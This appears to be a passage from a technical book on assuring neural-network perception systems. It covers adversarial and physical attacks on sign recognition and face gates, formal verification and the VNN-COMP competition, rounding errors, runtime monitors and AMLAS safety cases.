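An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often only slightly, to make a network give a wrong output. Training changes the weights to lower the loss. An adversarial example comes from the reverse problem, in which the weights stay fixed and the picture changes to raise the loss:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Here x is the original picture, δ the change, ε the limit on the size of the change, f the network, y the correct answer and L the loss. If ε is 2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, most people would not notice the change.

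A simple classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it computes a weighted sum of the 8,192 pixels in a 64 by 128 window, using positive and negative weights of equal size. If every pixel randomly becomes 2 levels brighter or darker, most of the effects cancel out, and the sum typically shifts by about √8,192, or 91, times the effect of one pixel. If every change pushes the sum in the same direction, it shifts by 8,192 times that effect. The worst change is therefore about 90 times as strong as random noise of the same size, so a detector can easily pass a test with random noise but fail one with worst-case changes.

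Deep networks are more complicated than that, but Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may explain part of their weakness. If so, more data alone would not remove that weakness. They recommend adversarial training, which adds altered pictures with correct labels to the training data. *RESBev* trains on two known attack methods and adds a third only in testing, because a network may learn to resist only the attacks it has seen.

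These tests measure the share of pictures for which a search finds a harmful change within the limit. A better search might find harmful changes that this one missed, so the true share may be higher than the measured share but cannot be lower.

### From research networks to cars on sale

Changing a digital picture requires access to the data, so the threat became more practical when researchers showed that printed objects could also fool networks. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues demonstrated that printed spectacle frames could make face recognition networks mistake the wearer for somebody else. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists a 2017 demonstration that hid a road sign from a network and a 2018 one that could also make a network report a false sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019)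 claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system.

Those demonstrations did not show how cars on sale would generally perform. In a study presented in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 that use cameras to read road signs. They reproduced three published attacks that hide signs from recognition systems, and prepared each with two research networks because they had no access to the cars' software. One car could read both stop signs and speed limits, and the other three could read one or the other. These five pairs of car and sign, tested with three attacks and two networks, made 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times.

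In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car read the sign correctly every time. In the other two, both with the same car, it missed the stop sign on all three runs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on networks other than the ones used to design them.

Three runs are very few. An attack that works 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs in about 5% of tests, and one that works 63% of the time would fail in all three just as often. Wang and colleagues also tested only in sunshine and at 5 mph. The study is therefore good evidence that these attacks rarely carry over to other systems, but weak evidence about any particular car.

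One reason for the difference is probably that the cars use networks unlike those in the research. Wang and colleagues propose another reason, that many cars keep signs in memory. They showed a sign to each parked car for as little as one second, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove on. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there.

With this design, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign in only 35% of approaches. With a 50% chance at each, it hides the sign in about one approach in 1,000. Wang and colleagues calculate that some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeed at most 6.6% of the time by this measure, even if the attacker knows the network.

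Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The car that missed the stop signs was one of those that remembered signs, and the car that didn't remember them resisted every attack. Memory also makes false signs more dangerous, because the car has to be fooled only once. If a false sign has a 10% chance of fooling the car at each of ten moments, it gets into the car's memory in 65% of approaches. Memory helps the pedestrian detector less than it helps with signs, because a person may have moved since the taxi last detected them.

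### Masks, photographs and screens at the gate

Sign attacks try to confuse the network. At the gate, an impostor can instead show the camera a false face, and presentation attack detection tries to recognise that what the camera sees is not a live person's own face. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), also known as ISO/IEC 30107-3, is the international standard for testing it. The main measures are:

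- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the detector takes for genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it takes for attackers.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks of one type that get past the complete system, including the face comparison.

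A mask that looks alive may still not resemble the passport holder, so the IAPAR can be much lower than the first rate. A low IAPAR can also be misleading, because a gate that refuses everyone has an IAPAR of zero. The 2023 edition therefore added a measure that combines the IAPAR with the share of genuine users the system refuses.

Testers have to report results for each type of attack separately. The standard gives an example with ten types of attack, in which one system detects 90% of attacks overall and another detects 85%. If the first system detects nine types every time and the tenth never, an attacker who discovers the tenth will always succeed. The standard rates the second system as more secure if it detects every type 85% of the time.

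DHS tested products for checking identity remotely. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one of 12 passive systems, which need no action from the user, kept its APCER within the test's limit. Three of the six active systems, which ask the user to do something, met the limit. The table applies some of the results to the example gate, which has 50,000 genuine travellers a day.

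| System | Attacks missed (APCER) | Genuine users refused (BPCER) | Genuine travellers refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | below 0.5% | below 250 |
| Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 2,400 |
| Unnamed, active | 0% | about 6% | about 3,000 |

A gate with its own cameras and lighting could do better or worse than these systems, so the last column only shows how burdensome the defence can become. The median for a group of products also doesn't show how well any one of them works. In an earlier DHS test, described in Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the median error rate for attacks with screens and printouts was 2%, but one system's was 88%. Error rates also varied with the type of phone.

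### Morphed passport portraits

A morph is a picture that blends the faces of two or more people. If a passport office accepts one as an applicant's portrait, two people may be able to use the same passport. At the gate, the digital signature on the chip is valid because the office issued the passport. The traveller's face is real, so presentation attack detection finds nothing wrong.

The comparison is the weak point. Suppose the embeddings of two people lie 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. A gate with a threshold of 0.7 can tell them apart. But if the morph's embedding lies halfway between theirs, it is 30 degrees from each and scores 0.87 with both, so the gate accepts either person. A threshold above 0.87 would reject the morph for both, but it would also refuse many genuine travellers with old portraits.

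NIST's *FATE MORPH* measures this weakness as the share of morphs that match both people, with the threshold set for an FMR of one in 10,000. It separately tests software that detects morphs, and reports the share the software misses when it wrongly flags 0.3% of ordinary pictures. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, results from 2026 showed that leading face recognition algorithms had become far more accurate over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. NIST's Mei Ngan hopes that better ways of telling twins apart will also help with morphs.

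*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) compares two ways of detecting morphs. Software that examines only the suspicious picture looks for traces of blending, and is often very poor at detecting morphs made with an unfamiliar program. Software that also uses a trusted live picture performs more consistently because it can compare the two faces. The second method suits the gate, which already takes a live picture.

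One of the best detectors of this type catches about 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pictures, according to Biometric Update. Nobody knows how common morphs are, but if five of the gate's 50,000 daily travellers carried one, the software would catch three or four of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so about one alarm in 140 would be real. Ngan suggests using such software in the background for now and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

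Preventing morphs is more effective than detecting them. Ngan and Grother recommend that passport offices take the portrait themselves, with a trained member of staff present, or have trusted photographers send it directly. The border authority can't impose this on other countries, but it could reduce false alarms by skipping morph detection for passports from countries that already follow this practice. It could also check fingerprints if the passport's chip contains them. Morphs in existing passports would remain usable until those passports expired, even if every country changed its rules today.

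### Images fed in behind the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker inserts a picture or video into the data after the camera, and so doesn't need to fool the camera. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device, so a product can pass a presentation attack test without any protection against injection. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts warn injection is also easier to repeat on a large scale. Border systems are fairly resistant to presentation attacks, but their growing reliance on digital transmission could expose them to injection.

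Faces generated by AI can enter a system by any of these routes, and each route needs a different test.

| Where the generated face appears | Relevant test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| On a screen or print in front of the camera | ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Share of attacks of each type taken for genuine |
| Blended into the passport portrait | NIST's morph evaluation | Share of morphs missed, and share that match both people |
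| In the data behind the camera | CEN/TS 18099 | Whether the system detects injected images and still accepts legitimate users |

A single error rate therefore cannot describe how well a product performs against deepfakes. A supplier who quotes one should also say how the fakes reached the software and which programs generated them.

CEN published its specification for detecting injection attacks, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), in November 2024. The 2026 edition, summarised in SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), does not cover presentation attacks or the evaluation of cryptographic protection, so a buyer has to have those tested separately. The laboratory iBeta began offering injection tests in June 2026, and Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned date for an international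 standard.

The gate has an advantage over a phone app here, because the authority owns the camera, the cable and the computer. It can physically secure them and have the camera sign each picture cryptographically, so that the computer rejects pictures from any other source. On a phone, the attacker may control the whole device, so the software has to look for signs of manipulation in the data.

### Attacks that nobody has tested

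Suppose a laboratory tries ten types of mask on the gate, 100 times each, and the gate rejects every attempt. If the trials are independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% for the success rate of each type. It gives no limit for an eleventh type, because the laboratory did not draw its ten types at random from all possible masks. ISO/IEC makes the same point about fake fingerprints, which can be made in tens of thousands of types from known materials alone, and results for one set of types do not carry over to another. The error rate also depends on the tester's skill, so another laboratory may get a different rate with the same type of mask.

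Testing more types of attack helps, especially if developers don't know them in advance. NIST keeps some of its morphs secret for this reason and adds new ones as morphing methods appear. The operator of a gate or a taxi fleet can similarly pay testers to invent attacks and scenes, and add every failure in use to the next round of tests. Each round covers more cases, but the tests still can't show how likely the system is to fail on the next new attack or scene.

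For some small changes to a picture, formal verification can give stronger assurance than testing, because it covers every change within a stated limit, including those no tester has tried. It can't cover every possible mask or flooded street in the same way, because nobody has a comparable definition of them.

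## Proving properties of a network mathematically

A 30-by-30-pixel colour picture of a traffic sign consists of 2,700 brightness values. If each value can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, there are 3^2,700 possible pictures, a number with 1,289 digits. An attack program can try only a tiny fraction of them, but formal verification can cover them all because it calculates with ranges of values instead of single pictures.

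### Stating the property

A property consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every one of them. For a picture x of a stop sign, it might be:

for every picture x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i, the score for "stop" is higher than the score for any other sign.

At the face gate, let x be a live picture of an impostor, p the embedding of the passport portrait, f the network and t the threshold. The property to prove is that cos(f(x′), p) stays below t for every x′ within ε of x. If x is a picture of the rightful holder, the cosine must instead stay above t for every such x′.

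The meaning of the limit ε depends on how distance is defined. The formula above limits the change in each value separately. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) instead limits the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One of the paper's test networks reads 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.3 allows every pixel to change by about 2.7 levels out of 255 at once, or a single pixel to change by 76 levels if only that pixel changes.

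A verification tool searches for a counterexample, an input in the set that violates the condition. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time without establishing either. A proof covers only the picture x and its neighbours, so the developer has to repeat the work for every picture in the test set.

### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs and computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2.5 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.1),

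where ReLU keeps positive values and sets the rest to zero. A positive output means "stop sign". The original picture is (1, 0), for which the output is 1, and ε is 0.2. We want to prove that the output stays positive for every x₁ from 0.8 to 1.2 and every x₂ from −0.2 to 0.2.

Interval arithmetic works out the range of each step from the ranges before it.

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.4. It is always positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged.
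2. x₁ + x₂ − 1.1 lies between −0.5 and 0.3, so after ReLU it lies between 0 and 0.3.
3. The output is therefore at least 0.6 − 2.5 × 0.3 = −0.15.

This does not prove the property, since −0.15 is negative. However, no input produces −0.15, because the 0.6 requires x₁ = 0.8 and the 0.3 requires x₁ = 1.2. Interval arithmetic combines them anyway because it does not account for both steps using the same x₁.

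Splitting the problem on the second unit solves this.

- If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.1, the second unit outputs zero. The output is x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.6.
- If x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.1, ReLU leaves the second unit unchanged. The output is 2.75 − 1.5x₁ − 3.5x₂, which is at least 2.75 − 1.8 − 0.7 = 0.25.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so the output is always positive. The first unit needed no split because its sign was already certain. With 50 undecided units, there can be 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) cases, which would take about 36 years to check at a million per second.

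Splitting the inputs also works here. If we halve the range of x₁, interval arithmetic gives lower bounds of 0.35 and 0.05, both positive. Splitting is practical for a network with five inputs, but halving the range of every value in the traffic sign picture would produce 2^2,700 cases.

### Reluplex and why the problem is hard

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports that general-purpose solvers could at first handle only networks with fewer than ten neurons. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that delays splitting as long as possible. It first ignores the rule that ties each ReLU's output to its input and solves the remaining linear problem. In the tiny network, it might propose x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.2 and an output of 0.3 for the second unit, which gives −0.15. But the second unit's input is then −0.1,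 so its output must be zero. Reluplex tries to repair such violations and splits a unit only if the repairs keep failing. Often it can leave most of the units unsplit.

Katz and colleagues used it on ACAS Xu, a prototype that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Some of the original proofs took days, and some never finished.

They also showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. This is because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) computes "a or b": it is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Enough of these units can represent any puzzle made of such conditions, and proving that the network's output never reaches a certain value amounts to proving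 that the puzzle has no solution. This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to verify than networks built from puzzles.

### Linear bounds and branching

Most leading tools now use linear bound propagation, which replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it. In the tiny network, the second unit's input z ranges from −0.5 to 0.3. On that range, ReLU(z) never exceeds the line 0.375z + 0.1875, which joins its two end points. Putting this line into the formula gives

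output ≥ 0.5625 + 0.0625x₁ − 1.9375x₂,

which is at least 0.225. This proves the property without any split, because the bound still contains x₁ and x₂ and so can't give x₁ two values at once.

The line costs a little accuracy. The true minimum is 0.25, so if the requirement were an output above 0.24, the linear bound would fail and the tool would have to split the unit. Branch and bound combines the two methods:

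1. Compute a linear bound for the whole set of inputs.
2. If the bound proves the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, pick an undecided unit and split the set into the inputs that make it positive and those that make it zero.
4. Repeat for each part, and drop each part as soon as its bound proves the property.

If the bounds are good, the tool drops most parts early and never comes near 10¹⁵ cases.

α,β-CROWN, a tool from several universities, does this on graphics processors. The α refers to the slopes of the lines. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below a ReLU, and α,β-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best final bound. The β refers to a way of including the conditions from each split in the bound.

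Results on ACAS Xu in a 2026 competition show the benefit of branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes linear bounds but never branches, proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which does branch, proved 139.

### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition VNN-COMP had eight teams and 20 benchmarks in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). In 2026 it had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each benchmark is a set of instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost, with settings their developers chose. A correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150,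 and a timeout earned none. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

The regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for. α,β-CROWN won it with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814. The same three tools led the extended track, which contained the other six benchmarks.

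α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 94%. That figure is flattering, because 1,080 instances came from one benchmark of very small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Of the 209 instances it left unsettled, 206 are in the following table, which gives its results on ACAS Xu and nine image benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
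|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advice | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, large image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| YOLO, simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| CORA, small image classifiers | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
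| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, the proposers had made the benchmarks harder by removing pictures that simple bounds could already handle. These shares therefore don't apply to ordinary pictures.

VGGNet16, the largest vision network in the competition, has 138 million weights, about as many as the largest FaceNet network. Its 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 weights, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their instances unsettled. A transformer multiplies values that all depend on the picture, and these products are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The type of network and the property can therefore matter more than the number of weights. This is discouraging for vision-language-action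 models, since the 7-billion-weight example in the section on computing has nearly 100,000 times as many weights as these transformers.

The traffic sign result matters most for a car. The three networks use weights of only +1 and −1 in most layers, which suits small computers. The best one classified 96% of German signs correctly. For nine pictures, the proposers asked whether the answer stayed the same when every pixel value could change by 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. This doesn't contradict Kuper and colleagues' expectation that low-precision networks would be easier to verify, because most of the properties were false. But it does show that high accuracy is little evidence of robustness.

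The YOLO benchmark is the most similar to the pedestrian detector. Its property holds if the network still detects the same object in at least one box, with sufficient confidence, after any allowed change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 instances, but for a much reduced network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A colour image of 2,560 by 1,440 pixels has about 1,400 times as many values. The property also sets no limit on false detections, so a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere would satisfy it.

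### Two pictures of a face

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a face network. The competition therefore provides no evidence that current tools could verify the gate's software, although VGGNet16 shows that size alone doesn't rule out verification.

Face verification is awkward to analyse because it compares two runs of one network. At the gate, the portrait in the chip doesn't change during a crossing, so a tool can treat its embedding as a fixed list of numbers and analyse only the run on the live picture. But cosine similarity divides by the length of the live picture's embedding, and computing that length requires squares and a square root, which are harder to bound than sums.

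If the authority also wants to allow for changes in the portrait, such as compression, the tool has to analyse both runs together. With 50 undecided units in each run, the number of possible cases rises from about 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. Bounding each run separately avoids this increase but doesn't account for how the values in the two runs are related. If corresponding numbers in the two embeddings both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, separate bounds allow them to differ by up to 0.2, even when the pictures are identical.

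Until recently, developers could not state such a property directly in the competition's standard format. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows non-linear conditions and properties over several runs or several networks. One simple property over two runs is monotonicity, which requires a larger input to produce a larger output. α,β-CROWN refuted all 50 monotonicity properties in a benchmark for ACAS Xu networks. These networks have five inputs, so the result shows that tools can check properties over two runs, but not that they can do so for face-verification networks.

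A Lipschitz bound may suit face pairs better. This is a number L such that the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. If each picture changes by at most ε, each embedding moves by at most Lε, so the distance between the two embeddings changes by at most 2Lε. Suppose the gate reports a match below a distance of 1.0, the embeddings of two strangers are 1.3 apart, L is 0.5 and ε is 0.2. The distance can't fall below 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, so the gate won't match them. Once a developer has computed L, the check takes hardly any time and works for every pair.

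A small L is hard to get. The usual method multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch distances. If that factor is 1.5 for each of 20 layers, L is about 3,300, and the same guarantee holds only for an ε below 0.00005. The networks that Murray tested had been trained to keep L small, and they classified digits, small pictures and tables of measurements. A face network would need similar training, and its bound would also have to cover the step that scales each embedding to length 1.

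### Small changes are not "any pedestrian"

The proofs in the competition cover very small changes. For the vision transformers, each pixel value may change by one level out of 255. In the earlier example, artificial fog changed the pixel values of a dark coat by 80 levels.

MetaRoom is more realistic because it includes camera movement. Its properties allow the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre either way, or to turn by 0.00025 degrees. At 36 km/h, the taxi travels a hundredth of a millimetre in a millionth of a second. Covering one metre of its approach to a single object would take 50,000 such proofs, and these would not cover changes in lighting as the sun moves.

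Wider limits reduce both a network's accuracy and the share of its answers that can be proved. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark of classifiers trained to be provable, measured six of them on 10,000 test pictures each. One network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, classified 84% of the pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer for 66% when each value could change by up to two levels. For a similar network with a limit of eight levels, the figures were 57% and 35%. A network that is right 57% of the time would be far too inaccurate for the pedestrian detector in the earlier example, which was allowed to miss only one encounter in 100,000, however many of its answers could be proved.

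Robustness also doesn't imply correctness. If the detector misses a woman in a dark coat in one image, a proof that its answer doesn't change within ε of that image proves that it misses her in all of those nearby images too.

A second network can be used to define larger and more natural changes. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator produces camera images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one of which is the distance. The property to prove is that another network estimates roughly the right distance from the generated image. A tool can then handle five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and a small range of those inputs can correspond to large changes in the image. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 instances and refuted 12. But such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a vehicle carrying a ladder. Similarly, a generator of pedestrians could stand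 in for the missing definition of a pedestrian, but the proof wouldn't cover a person carrying a mattress if the generator couldn't produce one.

### Faulty tools and rounding errors

A bug in the program that certifies a network can make its proofs wrong. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined an earlier certifier that used Lipschitz bounds. They took an ordinary digit-recognition network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This hardly changed the true bound, but a bug made the certifier compute a far smaller one and report that 98.42% of the 10,000 test pictures were both correctly classified and robust. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the pictures it had reported as robust. Someone who publishes a network online could use this trick to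 make it look safer than it is.

Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a certifier and proving its code correct with a program verifier. This is feasible because a Lipschitz check is short. Proving α,β-CROWN's code correct would be a much larger job because it is far more complex.

In the competition, the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can't check a proof this way, so they discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. This makes one result in 2026 doubtful. The tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 vision transformer instances, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, managed 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the proposers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed most of the instances with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. In 2024, a similar problem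 emerged with another tool, Marabou, on the same kind of network. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require tools to write out each proof in a form that a separate program can check. A border authority or taxi company that pays for a proof should ask for one in such a form.

A correctly proved property can still fail on real hardware, because most verification tools assume exact arithmetic, while chips round. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around one million are 0.0625 apart, so a network that adds 0.03 to 1,000,000 and then subtracts 1,000,000 gets 0 instead of 0.03. An output that was proved to be positive may therefore be zero or negative when the network runs.

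Murray used the certifier that he and Tobler had built to test how much this matters. For three normally trained networks, he found pictures for which the certifier's guarantee failed, but only at limits of about two millionths or less. At the usual limits, he found no failures among the certified test pictures. He then altered the digit network so that it added a million to every value in its last hidden layer and cancelled the addition in the next layer. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 pictures. For 24 of them, Murray found a second picture within the limit that the network classified differently. For a similarly altered network trained on CIFAR-10, he found such a picture for 370 of the certified pictures, or 7.9%.

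Rounding is therefore a minor problem for a developer who trained the network herself and a more serious one for a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier. To fix this, Murray computes a separate limit on the rounding error and requires the network's margin to exceed that as well. This eliminates few certificates on most of his networks.

### Contracts between perception and controller

Nobody can prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, but developers can prove what the rest of the car does if the detector works well enough. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an autonomous aircraft on a taxiway. A network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. The property to be proved is that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway.

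They first checked the controller and a model of the aircraft's movement, assuming every estimate was perfect, which reveals faults unrelated to the network. Then an algorithm worked backwards from the states in which the aircraft is off the taxiway and ruled out every sequence of estimates that could lead there. The remaining sequences form a contract. Any network whose estimates satisfy this contract is safe with this controller, whatever the network's design, and the contract is no stricter than necessary.

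A contract for the taxi might require that the detector never miss the same person in five consecutive frames. Suppose the taxi is travelling at 10 metres per second when a person comes into view 20 metres ahead, and one detection is enough to make it brake.

1. At ten frames a second, the detector reports the person within 0.5 seconds.
2. If the brakes take effect 0.3 seconds later, the taxi has travelled 8 metres by then.
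3. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 8.3 metres.

The taxi stops after 16.3 metres, 3.7 metres short of the person. This part is a proof and contains no neural network, but it depends on the model of the car. On a slippery road where the taxi can decelerate at only 3 m/s², it would need 24.7 metres and hit the person, even if the detector met its contract.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the detector satisfies the contract, because the proof would have to cover the network, the camera and every condition that affects the light. Instead, they use the contract to monitor the network's outputs while the system is running. They also derive simpler requirements from it for training and testing. For the taxi, testers would check such a requirement by counting how often the detector misses five frames in a row.

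However, a monitor can compare the network's estimates only with each other, not with the truth. If the detector reports a person in three frames and then loses her in the middle of the road, the monitor can detect the inconsistency and make the taxi brake. If the detector never reports her, the outputs look the same as those for an empty street, and the monitor has no inconsistency to detect. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that other sensors can sometimes supply the true state. The taxi's geometric lidar program could do so for anything solid in the car's path, provided that the program doesn't fail in the same conditions as the camera.

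## Making the case for release

The proof that the taxi stops in time is useful only together with evidence that the detector meets its contract and that the road isn't too slippery. A safety case joins such pieces. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its parts as claims, which are true or false, evidence, which establishes facts, and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claim. A good safety case also states its assumptions and its doubts. A small piece of the taxi's might look like this, with invented figures:

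- Claim: on dry streets by day, the detector misses at most one encounter in 100,000.
- Evidence: it missed nobody in 300,000 recorded encounters.
- Argument: by the rule of three, a higher miss rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time.
- Assumptions: the encounters are independent, and the recorded streets resemble those where the taxi will drive.
- Doubt: the annotators may have overlooked the same dark figures as the detector.

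Another 300,000 encounters labelled by the same people would not remove the doubt. A comparison with lidar might.

### AMLAS stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for one trained component while developers build the component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on the stop-sign detector from the section on requirements.

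1. Scoping. The team describes the detector, the car and the roads, and takes the detector's safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole car. Besides the limits on missed and false signs given earlier, the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. Requirements. The team translates these into terms that suit a trained model, here a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across the listed weather and lighting. Experts review the translation, or the team simulates a car whose detector meets it and observes what happens.
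3. Data. The team sets requirements for the images and records how well the images meet them. In the example, the images come from a different camera than the car's, so the team has to argue that the two are comparable.
4. Learning. The developers log each design choice and the reason for it. Several models pass the internal tests, and the developers choose the one with the best trade-off between missed and false signs.
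5. Verification. The model faces images that its developers have never used. These deliberately include too many hard cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. Formal verification can add proofs for small changes to the images.
6. Deployment. The car's computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the weights in fewer bits, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. It also plans how to detect, in use, that an assumption no longer holds.

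A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Each stage fills in part of a diagram in which boxes for claims branch into narrower claims until they reach evidence. In words, the top of the diagram reads roughly as follows:

- The detector meets its safety requirements in the described car and environment, assuming that the hazard analysis identified the right requirements.
  - The model meets them as developed.
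    - The 0.90 limit and the listed conditions correctly express the original requirements.
    - The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
    - The developers chose and trained the model in a suitable way.
    - Independent tests, and proofs where possible, confirm the result.
  - The model still meets them in the car.
    - Differences in hardware or software do no harm.
    - The tests on the car's computer succeed.
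    - Monitoring reveals broken assumptions, and the car or its operator responds safely.

Laying out the argument this way helps a reviewer find weak steps. For example, mean average precision measures how well boxes overlap in the image, whereas the 1.2-metre limit applies to distance on the street. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide appears 9.4 pixels wide from 80 metres away. A predicted box one pixel too wide and too high still has an intersection over union of about 0.82, which is a good score. But software that estimated distance from the box's size alone would place the sign 72 metres away, an error of almost 8 metres. Paterson and colleagues require the team to show that meeting the limit on overlap also satisfies the limit on distance. In this case the team could not show that, and the car would need lidar or a map to locate the sign.

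The assumption in the top line can also fail. When researchers applied AMLAS to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to return to the hazard analysis. Other researchers have used AMLAS for a pedestrian emergency braking system and a wildfire alert system, which is some evidence that it is practical. The stop-sign case is only an illustration, and Paterson and colleagues leave open how to choose precise safety metrics and how to justify the data requirements.

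### The parallel argument for the gate

The gate's top claim could be "Version 4.2 of the software, used at this terminal with an officer supervising, keeps false matches and refusals within the border authority's limits for adults with chip passports." The six stages still apply, but their contents change.

| Stage | Stop-sign detector | Face gate |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Roads, braking distance, other sensors | Terminal, travellers, officers, likely impostors |
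| Requirements | Misses and false detections per frame | FMR and FNMR at one threshold, with limits for lookalikes and for each group |
| Data | Signs in many kinds of weather | Several pictures per person, collected lawfully, including old portraits |
| Learning | The developer's own log | A supplier's log, which the authority may never receive |
| Verification | Rare and difficult scenes | Lookalikes, masks, morphs and injected images |
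| Deployment | The car's computer | The terminal's cameras and lamps, and the officers' procedures |

The authority usually buys its network, so its case may contain almost nothing about the learning stage. More testing of its own can only partly make up for this. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to combine prior confidence from the development process with test results. It distinguishes systems that act on separate demands, for which engineers state a probability of failure per demand, from systems in continuous control, for which they state failures per unit of time. The gate clearly belongs to the first group.

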